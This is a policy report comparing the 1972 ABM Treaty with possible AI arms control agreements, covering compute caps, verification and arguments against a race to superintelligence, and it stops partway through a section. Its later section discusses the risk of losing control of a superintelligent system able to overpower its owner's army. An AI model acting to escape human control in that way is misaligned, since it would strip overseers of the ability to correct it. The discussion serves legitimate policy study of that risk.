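# Arms control for AI on the model of the ABM Treaty

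## The ABM Treaty and the reasoning behind it

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002. The two governments deliberately left their cities almost undefended against each other's missiles, because a country without missile defences could not hope to win a nuclear war by striking first, and its rival would not need extra missiles to get through.

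Whether a treaty like the ABM Treaty could stop an arms race among AI states depends on how much of the reasoning of 1972 applies to them. AI states are those whose governments or companies develop the most advanced artificial intelligence, at present chiefly the United States and China. The reasoning of 1972 starts from an idea that most people find backwards, which is that a weapon can make war more likely even if it only shoots down incoming missiles. The US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the explanation.

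### Why a shield can be dangerous

McNamara made the argument in public three months later, in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). He said the United States deterred a nuclear attack by keeping the ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike, which strategists call a second-strike capability. He used "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces, not just the ability to shoot first.

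According to McNamara, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles underground, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. If 400 of those reached the Soviet Union, they would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry, so the United States could lose four out of five alert weapons and still do this much damage. When both sides have forces like these, each can do the other unacceptable harm even if the other strikes first, a condition known as mutual vulnerability.

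Whether such a condition is safe depends on what it gives leaders reason to do. The safe version is usually called strategic stability, a term with several rival meanings. The narrowest, which the Carnegie Endowment (2013) takes from the American arms negotiator Edward Warner, combines crisis stability, in which neither side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, with arms race stability, in which neither has a reason to build more of them. The two governments adopted something close to the first part in a joint statement of 1990, which defined strategic stability by the absence of incentives for a nuclear strike. They also promised to seek a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons (Troitskiy, 2021).

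The security dilemma underlies both parts. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and arms in reply, and both end up less safe than they began. McNamara's speech gives a clear example. He thought the Soviet Union was probably not seeking a first-strike capability, but he called the question irrelevant because the United States would keep its retaliatory forces strong whatever Soviet intentions were. On this view, planners had to assume "a worst plausible case". If Soviet planners followed the same rule, each side would arm against the other's capabilities and pay little attention to its intentions.

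A hypothetical case shows what a shield adds to this. Two rivals have 5,000 warheads each. A surprise attack would destroy 90% of the victim's warheads, leaving 500 to fire back. The prospective attacker then builds 500 interceptors, each of which can engage one warhead and has an 80% chance of stopping it.

| What the victim fires | Warheads launched | Interceptors stop | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
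| Everything, before any attack on it | 5,000 | 400 (8%) | 4,600 |
| The survivors of a first strike | 500 | 400 (80%) | 100 |
| The survivors, after a build-up to 9,000 warheads | 900 | 400 (44%) | 500 |

The same 500 interceptors are nearly useless to their owner if the other side strikes first with everything, but very useful if the owner strikes first and faces only the warheads that survive. Without interceptors, striking first cuts the number of warheads landing on the attacker from 5,000 to 500, a factor of ten. With them, it cuts the number from 4,600 to 100, a factor of 46. Leaders on both sides can work this out in a crisis, so the interceptors destroy crisis stability even though neither side has built more offensive weapons. The side with interceptors has a stronger reason to strike first, and the side without them has a stronger reason to launch before it loses its missiles.

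The interceptors also undermine arms race stability. The country that would be struck first still wants 500 of its warheads to reach their targets. Since the interceptors will stop 400, it needs 900 to survive the first strike. If one in ten survives, it must have 9,000 warheads, which is 4,000 more than before and eight more for each interceptor. The other country sees that these added warheads could also be used in a much larger first strike, which gives it a reason to buy more interceptors and missiles.

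The size of the effect depends on assumptions. The example supposes that only one warhead in ten survives however many the victim builds, which requires the attacker's forces to grow as well. A victim that put its new warheads on submarines at sea, where nearly all of them would survive, could restore the balance with about 400. It would need even fewer if the shield worked only 20% of the time and the victim knew this. But no one can fully test a missile defence short of a nuclear war, and planners who assume the worst plausible case will assume a higher success rate.

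Interceptors placed around missile silos instead of cities help more of their owner's warheads survive a first strike. This strengthens the owner's second-strike capability without doing much to weaken anyone else's. The reasoning of 1972 therefore applied to nationwide defenses, but not to every interceptor.

In the September speech, McNamara argued that if the United States deployed a heavy missile defence, the Soviets would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it. He called this arms-race pattern the "action-reaction phenomenon" (University of Toronto, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). The same speech announced an American deployment, but the warning was about a heavy system. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made the same argument to Congress for the finished treaty. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) explains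 that missiles with several independently aimed warheads were ready for deployment, and that national shields would have pressed each side to deploy more of them. The extra warheads would then have created pressure for more defensive sites.

*The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on the theories behind such treaties, sets out several objections to this reasoning. Some scholars doubt that anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds, or that governments can tell which kind a rival is building. Others hold that nuclear weapons make war between great powers so plainly suicidal that the exact mix of forces hardly matters. McNamara's own figures give some support to the second objection, since a country that needs 400 warheads and has 2,200 on alert could lose many to interceptors and still have enough. But that objection answers fears of a sudden first strike better than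 fears of an arms race, because planners who insure against the worst case will keep building whether or not a sane leader would ever attack. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because an interceptor that guards a silo may look just like one that guards a city. The treaty dealt with this by regulating things that a camera could record, such as where a launcher stood and which way a radar faced.

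### What the treaty allowed and forbade

The scholar David Holloway, cited in Russia in Global Affairs, finds the idea of strategic stability in the preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), although the treaty never uses the term. In the preamble, the two governments declare that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The treaty's sixteen articles implement that declaration through rules about equipment.

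Under Article I, the treaty's main prohibition, neither party may deploy a missile defence of its national territory or "provide a base for such a defense". The second clause matters as much as the first because it also bans preparations for a nationwide defence. When the State Department (1972) sent the treaty to Nixon, it explained that a "base" would include radars that could later serve a nationwide system, even if the owner had built them for another purpose.

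Article II defines an ABM system by its function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and then lists its "current" components: interceptor missiles, their launchers and their radars. Because the negotiators knew that the list would become outdated, the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), which accompany the treaty, provide that if either side created systems "based on other physical principles", the two would discuss specific limits and settle them by amendment. The State Department took this to mean that neither side could deploy such a system in the meantime. The Reagan administration later argued for a more permissive reading because it wanted to test weapons in space.

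Article III then lists the exceptions. Each party could have two defended areas, one centred on its capital and one around a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles, each with a radius of 150 kilometres and no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. An agreed statement kept the centres of the two areas at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not merge into a regional defence. These limits reflected what the two countries were already building more than any theory of how much defence to allow. The Soviet Union had a system around Moscow, and the United States was working on one near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The treaty allowed both, but it required the Americans to abandon a second site they had begun in Montana. According to Burr, Kissinger admitted in private to having "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites in the American proposals.

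In 1974 a protocol cut the allowance to one area each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks, and each could switch once to the other type of site. Congress soon closed the American site. The remaining defenses were small compared with the forces they faced. By McNamara's count the United States had 1,656 long-range missiles in 1967, and a hundred perfect interceptors could have stopped about 6% of them, even if each missile carried only one warhead. According to the official narrative printed with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

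A limit of 100 does little if a party can make each unit do the work of several, or store what it needs for a larger force. Most of the remaining articles block such workarounds. Launchers under construction, in repair or mothballed counted toward the limit, as working ones did. Test ranges could hold no more than fifteen launchers in total. Article V banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly, and an agreed statement extended the ban to interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Article IX barred both parties from placing their systems abroad or transferring them to other states, and the parties understood the transfer ban to cover blueprints too.

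Article V also forbade the parties to develop, test or deploy any system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. This was the treaty's most far-reaching rule, because it applied before deployment. Satellites can monitor a fixed site, but mobile systems can be moved, mass-produced and deployed across the country quickly, and a weapon in orbit could defend the whole country from the start. The ban on testing gave each party a chance to notice the other's programme while it was still small. The treaty did not restrict laboratory research, because neither side could have observed it.

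A country could disguise missile defences as other weapons. The Soviet Union had many anti-aircraft missiles, and a good enough anti-aircraft missile begins to resemble a missile interceptor. Article VI therefore forbade giving other missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode". The American delegation took that phrase to cover, for instance, testing an interceptor against a target with a flight path like a strategic missile's. Outsiders can only estimate what a weapon could do, but the testing rule let them judge it by what its owner had done with it on a test range. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* records that the treaty still drew no precise boundary between the systems it limited and defences against shorter-range missiles, and in the 1990s the United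 States had to open negotiations to define one.

Under Article XII, each party checked on the other by "national technical means", which meant its own satellites, radars and listening posts. Neither had a right to inspect the other's sites. The article forbade interference with these means and deliberate concealment that would impede them, although neither side had to change its existing construction practices. Confidence in this arrangement came from a decade of satellite photographs. In 1968, American analysts were sure that their satellites would have shown any new complex of Soviet intercontinental missiles. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* quotes an American intelligence report from that year, which stated flatly that the Soviet Union had established none in the past year.

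Officials at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, were less sure. One officer wanted the agency's representative on the American verification group to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do. The agency was particularly worried about mobile defences, which were much more expensive to watch than fixed sites. To search for them, it would have to photograph Soviet built-up areas twice every six months. In the worst case, that meant six launches a year of its main search satellite instead of four, at an extra cost of $96 million.

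Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise questions about compliance, volunteer information to answer them, and propose amendments. The commission could not issue rulings, but it was useful because it gave each side a private place to ask about what its satellites had seen before assuming the worst. According to the official narrative, in every case the United States raised there, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information showed it was harmless. That account is generous, as the history of one large radar will show.

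Article XV made the treaty unlimited in duration but let either party leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The American delegation announced in advance that failure to agree on fuller limits to offensive weapons within five years could be such an event. The United States eventually used the clause for a different reason, to build a national missile defence. The *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* summary dates the notice to 13 December 2001 and the withdrawal to 13 June 2002, with ground-breaking at a new site in Alaska a few days later. The negotiators could accept a warning as short as six months because a national shield would take far longer to build, with the radars taking longest.

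### Radars as a warning of breakout

In arms control, breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. A party that wanted to break out of the ABM Treaty could have hidden interceptors by building and storing them inside a factory, but it could not have hidden the large phased-array radars that a missile defence of that period depended on. These radars steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, and can follow many objects at once. They were enormous, complicated buildings that took years to finish. *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control*, a 1986 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, judged that the pace of radar construction was very likely the tightest limit on how fast either country could deploy a national defence.

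The negotiators therefore wrote stricter and more technical rules for radars than for anything else. They defined a radar's "potential" as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres, and they agreed not to deploy phased-array radars with a potential above three million except for listed purposes. A radar that emitted 30 kilowatts through an antenna of 100 square metres would be exactly at the limit. The parties set the limit at the value they assigned to the smaller of the two large radars then being built at Grand Forks.

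The United States and the Soviet Union could not ban large radars altogether, because both needed them to warn of an attack, and a country that cannot detect an attack is more likely to panic. Article VI instead required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward. From there a radar can detect incoming missiles, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior.

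In 1983 the United States announced that it had found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the Soviet border. Soviet officials said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose exempt from the rule. But some of them privately acknowledged, in a reference note of December 1986, that it contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced the interior. George Washington University has published the note in translation.

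American officials saw the violation as a loss of warning time. A 1988 White House paper that Powell forwarded to Reagan (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*) reports that experts across the government agreed on why the ban on such radars was essential: their construction "takes years" and so gives warning that a party is moving towards a nationwide defence. Most of these experts thought the part-built radar had already reduced that warning. They disagreed about whether to declare a material breach, the legal step that would have let the United States suspend the treaty, though the paper notes that no agency wanted to suspend any part of it. In 1989 the Soviet Union offered to tear the radar down.

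The Krasnoyarsk episode largely supports the negotiators' choice to regulate the location and direction of radars. American intelligence found the radar while it was still under construction, and the rule made the Soviet explanation less convincing, since a government can misstate what a radar is for but not which way it points. But detection did not bring a quick remedy, as six years passed between the announcement and the Soviet offer. The dispute also fed suspicions of a wider plan. Twenty US senators argued that a radar so deep inland gave up at least six minutes of warning time and made sense only as part of a missile defence. The United States had also built questionable phased-array radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of them near the edge of American territory. Washington answered that older radars had stood at those sites before 1972, but the Los Angeles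 Times commentary considered the new ones as clear a violation as Krasnoyarsk.

### The conditions of the bargain

The ABM Treaty's text and the record around it point to four conditions that made it possible. A treaty among AI states on the same model would need each of them, or a substitute that serves the same purpose.

1. Two parties. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had arsenals large enough to matter to the bargain. Each had one rival to watch and one government to persuade, and a commission with two members could handle their quarrels. The ban on transfers helped to keep it that way.

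2. Visible hardware. The treaty limited launchers, interceptors and radars, and it set the limits in terms that satellites could check from outside: number, place, size and direction. Where visibility ran out, as with laboratory research, the limits ran out too.

3. Slow construction. A nationwide defence needed years of building in the open. A party that saw its rival begin could respond before the rival gained anything, so neither had to trust the other very far, and a six-month withdrawal clause was tolerable.

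4. Accepted vulnerability. Each side already lay open to the other's missiles, and by 1972 each was willing to write that fact into law and live with it. This was the least secure of the four. Kissinger had advised Nixon in 1969 that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest, since a stronger Soviet ability to retaliate might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. Under Reagan, instructions to an American delegation, printed in the State Department's same *Foreign Relations* volume, named mutual vulnerability as the treaty's "conceptual basis" and told the delegates not to accept any wording that called it a workable long-term solution.

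## What an AI version of the treaty would limit

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles and left the missiles themselves to other agreements. An AI treaty could likewise set a defence limit, which would stop a state from using AI to shield itself against a rival's retaliation. Most proposals would instead set a development limit, by capping how large a model anyone may train or by forbidding certain research, which would stop a state from building more capable AI for any purpose. People can call either kind of limit analogous to the ABM Treaty, but the two need separate names because an argument for one often fails for the other.

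Only a limit on defences would require governments to stay vulnerable on purpose, as the ABM Treaty did. A limit on development would require both sides to give up a capability that neither yet has, and is closer to the Cold War treaties on nuclear testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a full AI treaty, with a draft in fifteen articles. It cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for its numerical ceiling, and takes its language on monitoring from the ABM Treaty.

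In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". He writes that some earlier agreements rested partly on the parties accepting that they were vulnerable, but that a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, most directly applies the treaty's limits on defences to AI. It argues that AI projects should remain vulnerable to sabotage, much as cities remained vulnerable to missiles under the ABM Treaty. That implies a limit on hiding or fortifying data centres, an idea that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises as an open question. Such a limit makes sense only if the threat of sabotage is an effective deterrent.

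Neither kind of limit binds the United States and China today. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that neither would restrain anything or include verification.

### AI for missile defence and for finding hidden forces

The limit closest to those in the 1972 treaty would be on AI that improves missile defence, for instance by telling warheads from decoys or assigning interceptors to targets. AI that helped to find submarines and mobile launchers would also protect an attacker from retaliation, because the attacker could destroy their missiles before they could be fired.

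In the earlier example of two rivals with 5,000 warheads each, the victim could cancel out a shield of 500 interceptors by putting about 400 new warheads on submarines. If the attacker could find and sink half of those submarines in its first strike, 300 warheads would reach their targets instead of 500, and the victim would have a reason to build again. How much this matters depends on whether AI can find submarines, which is disputed.

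It is hard to say what the treaty would cap. Governments could count interceptors, launchers and radars as they did in 1972, but software increasingly determines how well these work. A hundred interceptors with a 50% chance of success stop about 50 warheads. If better software raises the chance to 90%, they stop about 90, which would have taken 180 interceptors with the old software. Satellite images would not show the change. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one, and that a state could update its software as soon as the inspectors left.

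Inspectors of nuclear weapons have had physical evidence to rely on. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of two Soviet types that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal what an AI system will do.

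Lamberth and Scharre suggest getting around this by limiting the physical object and ignoring the software. Governments worried about swarms of intelligent armed drones could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not. The same approach to missile defence would cap interceptors and the sensors that search for hidden forces, such as underwater listening arrays and radar satellites. Such a treaty would not need to mention AI. It would be the ABM Treaty with added limits on sensors, and it would conflict directly with American policy. In January 2025, President Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defences called the Golden Dome. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists it among signs that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence and neglecting cooperation.

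A cap like this would restrict civilian technology less than the alternatives, since interceptors have no civilian use. It would still weaken protection somewhat against a missile launched by accident or by a small nuclear power. Sensors would be harder to limit, because satellites that can track a missile launcher can also track ships and floods. The treaty would also have to allow software that helps officers tell a real attack from a false alarm, just as the 1972 treaty allowed early-warning radars.

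### AI for cyber defence

The logic of the 1972 ABM Treaty could also apply to computer networks. Suppose two AI states can each damage the other's power grids and banks through cyberattacks, and this restrains them both. If one of them used AI to fix nearly every vulnerability in its own systems, it could attack with less fear of retaliation. A faithful copy of the treaty would then limit the AI used to fix those vulnerabilities.

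A cap on cyber defence has no obvious unit. Cyber defence consists of reading code, finding flaws and repairing them. Nobody would want a quota on repairs, and the computing power used for them looks like any other computing. A rival could see repairs to widely used software, because manufacturers publish them, but not repairs to a closed military network. A published repair also protects the rival if it runs the same software, whereas the missile interceptors around Moscow did nothing to protect Washington.

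The same model can also serve attack and defence. To check that a flaw is real, a defender may use the model to show that someone could exploit it, which is the same work an attacker would do before breaking in. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its unprecedented capabilities for cyberattack, according to a commentary in Persuasion that calls for a global moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Restricting such a model also limits its use by engineers who could find flaws in the software they maintain. Anthropic could reverse its decision whenever defenders were ready, but lifting a treaty cap would require both governments to agree.

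Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually harden all critical systems, but they expect a period before then in which AI can attack systems that AI has not yet secured. They conclude that better defences alone cannot make advanced AI safe. This period is another reason not to cap defences, because a cap would prolong it.

A cap would leave hospitals exposed to more attackers than the ABM Treaty did. Supporters could reply that the treaty left hospitals exposed too, and that both governments judged this better than the alternative. But only a few governments could exploit an American city's lack of missile defences, and all of them had to fear retaliation, whereas any criminal group that finds a flaw in a hospital's unrepaired software can exploit it. Negotiators could not easily exempt hospitals and banks, because they share much of their software with armies, and a repair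 that reached every hospital would soon reach the army as well.

The gain in stability would also be small, since a state that could no longer retaliate through cyberattacks would still have its missiles. A cap on defenses for the networks that control those missiles would do harm, because protecting these networks, like placing interceptors around missile silos, makes a first strike less attractive.

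American and Chinese specialists propose restricting attacks but not defences. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported two such proposals in September 2026. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to ban AI that autonomously attacks nuclear command systems and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. These rules share the ABM Treaty's aim of stability but pursue it by making vulnerable systems safer.

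### Large training runs and automated AI research

A development limit would apply earlier, when a company or government creates a model. A model acquires most of its abilities in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. The total number of arithmetic operations in a run is its training compute. A treaty can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which its rules apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set thresholds, and their strictest caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

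Article I of the ABM Treaty banned a nationwide defence and any "base" for one, such as large radars. Large training runs could be AI's equivalent of such a base, since the same general model might later direct interceptors, search for submarines and break into networks. If so, negotiators could limit these runs without having to predict which use would upset the balance.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 operations and requires prior approval above 10^22. It also requires governments to declare and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The other times in the table are scaled from these by the number of chips, on the generous assumption that larger clusters lose no efficiency.

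| Training compute | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (approval needed above this) | 7.3 days | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 10^24 operations (banned above this) | 2 years | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10^27 operations (the highest of the strict caps) | 2,000 years | 3.2 years | 117 days |

A data centre with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An observer could therefore see the building that made a forbidden run possible, but might have little more than a day to notice the run. This makes data centres a better counterpart of the radars than training runs are. The analogy is still weaker than it looks, because in 1972 neither side had the radars for a nationwide defence, and building them would have given years of warning. The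 data centres that could break a cap of 10^24 operations already exist and do ordinary commercial work.

A small lead in AI could threaten stability because a state could use it to develop better AI and better weapons sooner, until its rivals could no longer catch up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies chips that could enforce rules on their own use, warns that this feedback could undermine both nuclear and conventional deterrents. It adds that the problem could persist even under an agreement that had dealt with the other risks of AI, including loss of human control.

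The feedback would be strongest if AI did the research itself. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research. A cap on training does not prevent such research, because the models doing it are already trained. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing forbidden research.

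Better training methods also weaken the cap itself. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train now could be matched under a cap of 10^24 in about two years. Their draft therefore bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or reduce the compute needed to train it, along with work on more efficient AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could enforce such bans but leaves open which research they should cover. The ABM Treaty did not restrict laboratory research, but a limit on AI development would have to do so or else keep lowering its threshold.

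It would also harm civilian uses of AI more than any other candidate would. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and a cap on general models would hold back medicine and science along with weapons. Scher and colleagues would limit the harm by letting people keep using existing models and exempting work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. They admit that their plan would still mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under a compute cap through better data and methods, which would reduce both the harm to civilian uses and the restraint the cap imposes.

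Daley examines a less demanding arrangement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring but would not limit the size of the runs. He calls such warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap". Like the ABM Treaty's rules on radars, the arrangement would give each side time to react. But Daley acknowledges that a state that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to give its rival that time.

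Of the three candidates, only large-scale training has a countable quantity and visible hardware that bear directly on AI. A treaty on training would limit development, and it would resemble the 1972 treaty mainly in that treaty's ban on providing a "base" for a nationwide defense. It would aim to keep either state from reaching a point where it no longer had to fear the other, without requiring either to leave itself undefended.

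### The treaty's articles rewritten for AI

Few published works match individual articles of the ABM Treaty with AI equivalents. The pairings below are this report's own and illustrate a treaty that would limit AI training. Several provisions draw on the draft by Scher and colleagues, but no government has proposed them.

| ABM Treaty | Nearest AI provision |
|---|---|
| Article I: no nationwide missile defence, and no base for one | No AI that could remove the other party's ability to retaliate, and no base for it in training runs above an agreed size |
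| Article III: up to 100 interceptors at each permitted site | Larger runs only at declared sites and for listed purposes, such as medicine |
| Article IV: up to 15 launchers at agreed test ranges | Medium-sized experimental runs at declared sites, using approved methods |
| Article VI: no upgrading of other missiles or radars, and no testing of them "in an ABM mode" | No further training that gives a permitted model forbidden abilities |
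| Article XII: no interference with satellites and no deliberate concealment | The same rule, applied to data centres and chips |
| Article XIII: a consultative commission | A joint commission that can also change the thresholds |
| Article XV: withdrawal on six months' notice | Withdrawal on notice, after giving up the largest chip clusters |

The general ban is hard to apply because nobody can tell in advance what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty with their ban on superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that, so their draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The ABM Treaty similarly judged missiles by how their owners had tested them.

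The ABM Treaty's exception for a limited defense would work poorly in an AI treaty. A hundred interceptors near Moscow could not defend the rest of the Soviet Union, so the exception was safe as long as the numbers stayed low. A model trained at one permitted site, however, can be copied and used anywhere. An AI treaty would therefore have to limit what an exempt model could do, which governments cannot measure well. The draft relies on supervision instead. Its technical body could approve training runs above the ban's threshold for purposes it considered safe, but either the United States or China could veto the approval.

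Test ranges pose a similar problem, because an experimental training run leaves behind a working model, whereas a missile test uses up the missile. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the draft would therefore require a developer to show its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ABM Treaty's phrase "in an ABM mode" has no good equivalent for AI, because an outsider could watch a missile's flight path but cannot watch what developers ask a model to do.

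Upgrades were a secondary concern in 1972 but would be a central one in an AI treaty. Article VII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* allowed both parties to modernise the defences they were permitted to keep. An AI treaty could hardly be as permissive, because better methods would erode its main limit. Developers can also turn a permitted model into a forbidden one by training it further, which is called post-training. The draft caps post-training of existing models at 10^23 operations. By the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

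The rule against concealment needs the least rewriting. Scher and colleagues repeat the ABM Treaty's language on national technical means almost word for word, and extend the term to cyber espionage. They also count broken or surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, much as the ABM Treaty counted mothballed launchers. But satellites cannot show what the chips inside a building are doing, so the draft also puts inspectors on the other side's territory, which the 1972 treaty did not do.

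A commission for AI would need more power and speed than the one created under the 1972 ABM Treaty, which could discuss complaints and propose amendments. The parties to the ABM Treaty reviewed it every five years, but an AI treaty's compute thresholds would be obsolete long before a five-year review. Under the draft AI treaty, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Few governments have let an international official alter a central term of an arms treaty, even for a month.

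The two cases differ most clearly on withdrawal. Six months' notice was tolerable in 1972 because missile defences were slow to build. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty because the fastest frontier data centre so far took roughly that long to build. His scenario is an outside country that has obtained the chips and is only starting to build. Notice gives much less protection between two AI states that already have large data centres, because either could break a cap of 10^24 operations within hours of leaving. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. The ABM Treaty had no such requirement, and the United States kept everything it owned when it left in 2002. A government that had to disarm before it could leave might well refuse to join.

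The rule that early-warning radars must be on the edge of the country and face outward has no counterpart for AI, because a data centre's location doesn't show what it is used for. Article IX's ban on transfers has a counterpart for hardware, since the draft by Scher and colleagues would normally bar sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. A ban on transfers would come too late for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run or change, because a government cannot take back what thousands of people have already downloaded.

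## The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of binding limits have to explain why a government would give up a technology that its own strategists expect to be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the strategists' assumptions, which make a race to superintelligence look necessary, and argues that the same assumptions make the race too dangerous to run. The title refers to proposals for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first American atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project in November 2024.

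### How the argument for racing turns on itself

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, so that its rivals could no longer credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Otherwise, a state could safely come second. The case also assumes that governments understand this advantage and put their own survival first, since a state's rivals would not be racing if they didn't.

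Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions, and a state would have to survive all of them to win. The first is war. If an American project would end China's ability to retaliate, China has a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not grasp the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race. But if China did not grasp the stakes, it would not be racing, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Tight security would stop China from keeping up through leaks, but that would give it a reason to strike.

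The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if, as racers assume, a lead in AI would be decisive. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene, so a lead becomes decisive only if the leader's AI improves extremely fast. Engineers would then have very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Losing control would also do the most damage in this case, because a system able to defeat every foreign army could defeat its owner's army too.

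The third danger arises if a country succeeds in building a superintelligence. The company, project leader or agency that controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign states, and could stage a coup much more easily. Katzke and Futerman direct this point at Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy from China.

The danger of war is the least certain of the three. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also warn of war and loss of control in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they doubt that one nuclear power would attack another over work that looks harmless. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. But they add that governments risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.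 They also see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though it might start if Americans insist that a race is under way.

The argument assumes that a lead in AI would be decisive, a question the report takes up later. Someone who expects a lead to be useful but not decisive can reject the race without wanting a treaty. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that in 2024 most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, but they think the United States could pursue one without racing to superintelligence.

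### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Governments might be unable to avoid a race even if it would be a disaster for everyone. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma is a better model. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it fears the other will.

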